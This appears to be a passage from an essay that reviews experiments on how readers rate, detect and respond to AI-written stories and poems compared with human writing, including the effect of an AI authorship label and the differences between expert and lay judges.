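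Readers were less transported by ChatGPT's stories than by stories that amateur student writers produced for course credit. Psychologists use "transported" to mean absorbed in a story's world, with attention, imagery and feeling all engaged. Readers found ChatGPT's stories about as novel and entertaining as the students'.

Sears and Weisberg's readers found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing, which seems to contradict Appel and colleagues' result, but the two studies differ in nearly every respect, including the language, the prompts and the human authors. The number of stories probably matters most for how far each result generalises. Appel and colleagues used 100 human and 100 chatbot stories, so one dull student writer could hardly affect the average, though each story had fewer than two readers on average. Their result is the better guide to how one chatbot compared with ordinary people,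 but it dates from 2023, and a student's first attempt in 50 minutes is not a high standard.

Appel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap in absorption, using a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into categories such as positive emotion or personal pronouns. ChatGPT's stories had more positive-emotion words, fewer personal pronouns, and fewer words about time, space and motion. They then ran a mediation analysis, which tests how much of a difference between two groups a third factor accounts for, and they attribute the gap to the pronouns. Pronouns usually refer to characters and keep the reader aware of whose story it is.

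The idea that pronouns absorb readers fits other evidence. Models also removed pronouns when they edited student essays, and the new Wisting novel has fewer of them than the old ones. But nobody varied the pronouns while holding the rest of the story constant. A story with many pronouns usually has people doing things to each other, and that may be what absorbs readers. Rewriting the same stories with more pronouns and testing them again would help show whether the pronouns themselves matter.

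### Better than Shakespeare at seeming human

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the best-known test with famous authors. They had an early version of ChatGPT write poems in the style of ten poets, including Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, and asked non-experts to tell the imitations from genuine poems. The readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, and random guessing would almost never score that far below 50% over so many. They judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written more often than the real ones.

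*Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets* (Gülen, 2024) describes a second experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 696 new participants rated poems on qualities such as beauty and emotional impact. The researchers told some participants that a person wrote the poems, told others that AI did, and told the rest nothing. ChatGPT's poems got better ratings for rhythm and beauty, among other qualities. This partly explains the mistakes in the first experiment, because people assumed that the poems they liked were by humans.

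Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were simpler, so readers who aren't used to poetry could follow them immediately and may have mistaken the difficulty of human poems for the incoherence of a machine. If so, the experiment measured how quickly people understood a poem. Hardly anybody understands a hard poem on a first reading in an online survey, and people who love Plath have usually read her more than once. The model tested is also several generations old now, though later models' poems are, if anything, easier to follow.

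Readers with more training sometimes do better. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 professional translators three Italian short stories, one by a person and two by ChatGPT-4o. The average result was inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators told the stories apart. Nearly as many got them the wrong way round, so it is unclear how much skill the successful ones had. In Farrell's companion study, *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), 20 readers compared two ChatGPT-4o stories with one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, without knowing who wrote them. They rated the machine's stories slightly higher on average, but 20 readers and one Moravia story are too small a sample to support much of a conclusion.

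The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a larger, informal test in 2025. He posted eight stories of about 350 words each on his blog, some written by AI and others by established authors such as Robin Hobb. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author in a blind test* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI-written ones. Lawrence (2025) found this disheartening and hoped that AI would soon reach a limit in the arts. One commenter on his post was relieved that two of their three favourites were by people. Readers can prefer the AI-written stories on average even when many individuals prefer the human ones.

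Lawrence's and Farrell's readers weren't comparing each story with a particular author's work, so these experiments can't show whether the machine sounded like anyone. Porter and Machery used imitations but asked whether a person had written them, not whether they sounded like the poet. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* cites an experiment that comes closer to measuring likeness. Undergraduates who had received some training in the style of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft still couldn't reliably distinguish his prose from GPT-4's imitations. But Lovecraft's style is so pronounced that he may be one of the easier authors to imitate, and the training probably taught students to look for the same obvious features that the model reproduces.

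### What the label changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of an AI label by giving all readers the same text and changing only the stated author. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that readers rated stories lower when they thought AI had written them, whether or not it had. Appel and colleagues cite similar results by Messingschlager and Appel, whose readers were less absorbed in contemporary fiction when it was labeled as AI-written. The label had less effect on science fiction, perhaps because a machine author seems to suit the genre.

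PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the largest set of experiments on how readers react to an AI label, sixteen studies with 27,491 participants. Participants read poems and stories by ChatGPT and rated them for quality, creativity and how enjoyable they were. The researchers tried to soften the reaction to the label by changing the story's perspective, presenting the AI as more human, and describing the writing as a collaboration. Justin Berg, a co-author of the research, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that "nothing reliably reduced the bias".

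But a lower rating doesn't always mean that people read less. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write one story in the style of Jason Brown, an acclaimed American author, and gave it to more than 650 people in the United States in December 2024. They told half of them that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. Those who were told it was by AI judged the story more harshly, but they were just as willing to spend money and time to finish it.

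Publishers seem to take accusations of AI use seriously. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost publishing deals, or had their books withdrawn from shops, after such accusations. If *Bot or not* is right, most buyers would not have noticed any use of AI.

Readers may have good reason to think less of a story when it is labelled as machine-written. Somebody who reads a memoir of bereavement and then learns that its author made up the dead child has good reason to think less of the book, though the words haven't changed. A novelist promises less than a memoirist, but many readers still take a novel as one person's account of how things look to them, so the author's identity is part of what they are judging. Il Foglio is therefore too quick to call the label effect a prejudice and to argue that readers who want a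 life and hard work behind a story are only following a reassuring habit. The label effect still shows nothing about the quality of the prose, since both groups read the same text.

### Ease and voice

Expert and lay readers often disagree about the same passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons they give, using the first round of the experiment with 50 imitated authors. In that round, the 28 expert judges and the general readers had to explain each choice in two to five sentences and quote the text in support.

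The lay readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity. They often preferred a passage because it was "easier to follow" or because it moved them, but rarely analysed how it had done so. Experts wrote about narrative voice, interiority (the sense of being inside a character's mind), and particular images and sentence structures, including whether these served the meaning of the whole.

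Readers applying these different criteria would disagree about a lot of default prose. The candle in the wind that the prompted GPT-4o added to Han Kang's birth scene makes the intended feeling clear to readers who want that guidance, but those who ask what it adds to this particular birth will notice that it would suit any other hardship equally well. The fine-tuned model's rice bowl on the gas burner is as easy to follow and much more particular, which may be why lay and expert readers both favoured the fine-tuned models.

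Experts and lay readers may give different reasons partly because they use different vocabulary. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who traces how American writing programmes replaced the slogan "Show, don't tell" with "Find your voice". Nearly all the experts came from such programmes, so we would expect them to write about voice. A lay reader who says that a story "flows" may be responding to the same rhythm that an expert would describe as syntax. But vocabulary can't explain why the two groups also made different choices when they judged the prompted passages.

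The experts' tastes are not a neutral standard either. All 28 lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35, and had come through a small number of highly selective programmes. Readers of romance or crime fiction may also be experts in what they read, with different priorities. Ease of reading is a virtue, but the lay readers in these experiments are online workers paid to read a page, so it probably matters more to them than it would to someone who had chosen the book.

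### When writers learned what they had chosen

After the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them that a machine had written some of the passages they preferred. Some writers were shocked. Others questioned the criteria they had used, or tried to explain the result using what they knew of the technology. Some contrasted how people write with how models do, and some concluded that they had underestimated what AI could do.

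Many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, and some doubted their professional judgement altogether. As a group, they came to see the purpose of writing less as producing beautiful prose and more as the process and the intention behind it.

The writers had reason to change their minds. They had accepted the aim of writing well in a recognisable voice, and a machine had just done that to their satisfaction. Many of them probably cared about intention before the study too, but had no reason to separate it from the quality of the result. A sceptic could still call the change convenient, since it came just after the writers had lost on the old criterion. It also resembles the label effect, in which people value the same words differently once they know who wrote them.

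The writers may have lost more confidence than the evidence justifies. They had been good at rejecting text that models wrote from a prompt, which is how most people use models. Failing to spot a fine-tuned imitation on a single page is weak evidence about whether a writer could judge a manuscript.

The writers also saw a threat to their income. They called for publishers and online platforms to require disclosure of AI use, for stronger copyright protection and for unions to resist the commercial use of machine-written text. They also wanted writing programmes to emphasise exceptional and unusual styles more, but this offers limited protection, since somebody could buy an unusual writer's books and train a model on them.

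### Does preference show quality?

One answer to the question in the title of the New Yorker essay *What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?* is that if readers like it, it is good. Every measure of literary quality we have comes down to what some group of readers thinks, and a blind test at least prevents them from judging the author's reputation. Anyone who dismisses the 1,682 readers of *Bot or not* has to explain whose opinion should count. Trained writers also preferred the fine-tuned model's passages on quality, though by a modest margin. Weisberg thinks people need to update their idea of what AI can do, which seems correct for short texts.

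The other possible explanation for high ratings is that readers prefer familiar, easy prose, which flat writing provides. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University quoted in Il Foglio, thinks that models learn to be a sort of average, inoffensive person who can please almost anyone. Chat models are trained to produce text that people prefer, and asking people online to rate short texts is much the same test. High ratings show that the training worked, and would be expected whether or not the stories are good by another standard.

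If every favourable rating counts as evidence of blandness, as this argument can imply, no result could count in favour of machine-written fiction. The argument also fits some of the evidence badly. Fine-tuned models write in the styles of Han Kang and Roxane Gay rather than an average style, and readers preferred their passages by a wider margin than those of prompted models. If readers wanted only familiar prose, the passages in default style should have done best.

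The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because a reader can rate one text highly even if the model's texts are flat, meaning that they closely resemble one another. None of these experiments gave readers enough of one model's fiction to notice the resemblance.

A better test would have people read and rate one story a day for a month, with some reading stories by a single model and others reading stories by thirty different authors. If flatness matters to readers, the model's ratings should start high and fall. If they stayed high, that would suggest most readers don't mind the sameness critics complain about, as the popularity of formulaic fiction already suggests. People who read a lot of machine prose seem to get better at recognising it, but that doesn't show that they tire of it.

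A long book might produce the same effect in less than a month. A novel of 80,000 words is as long as 200 of the stories in Appel and colleagues' experiment, so a model that uses the same gesture once every 400 words would use it 200 times in the novel.
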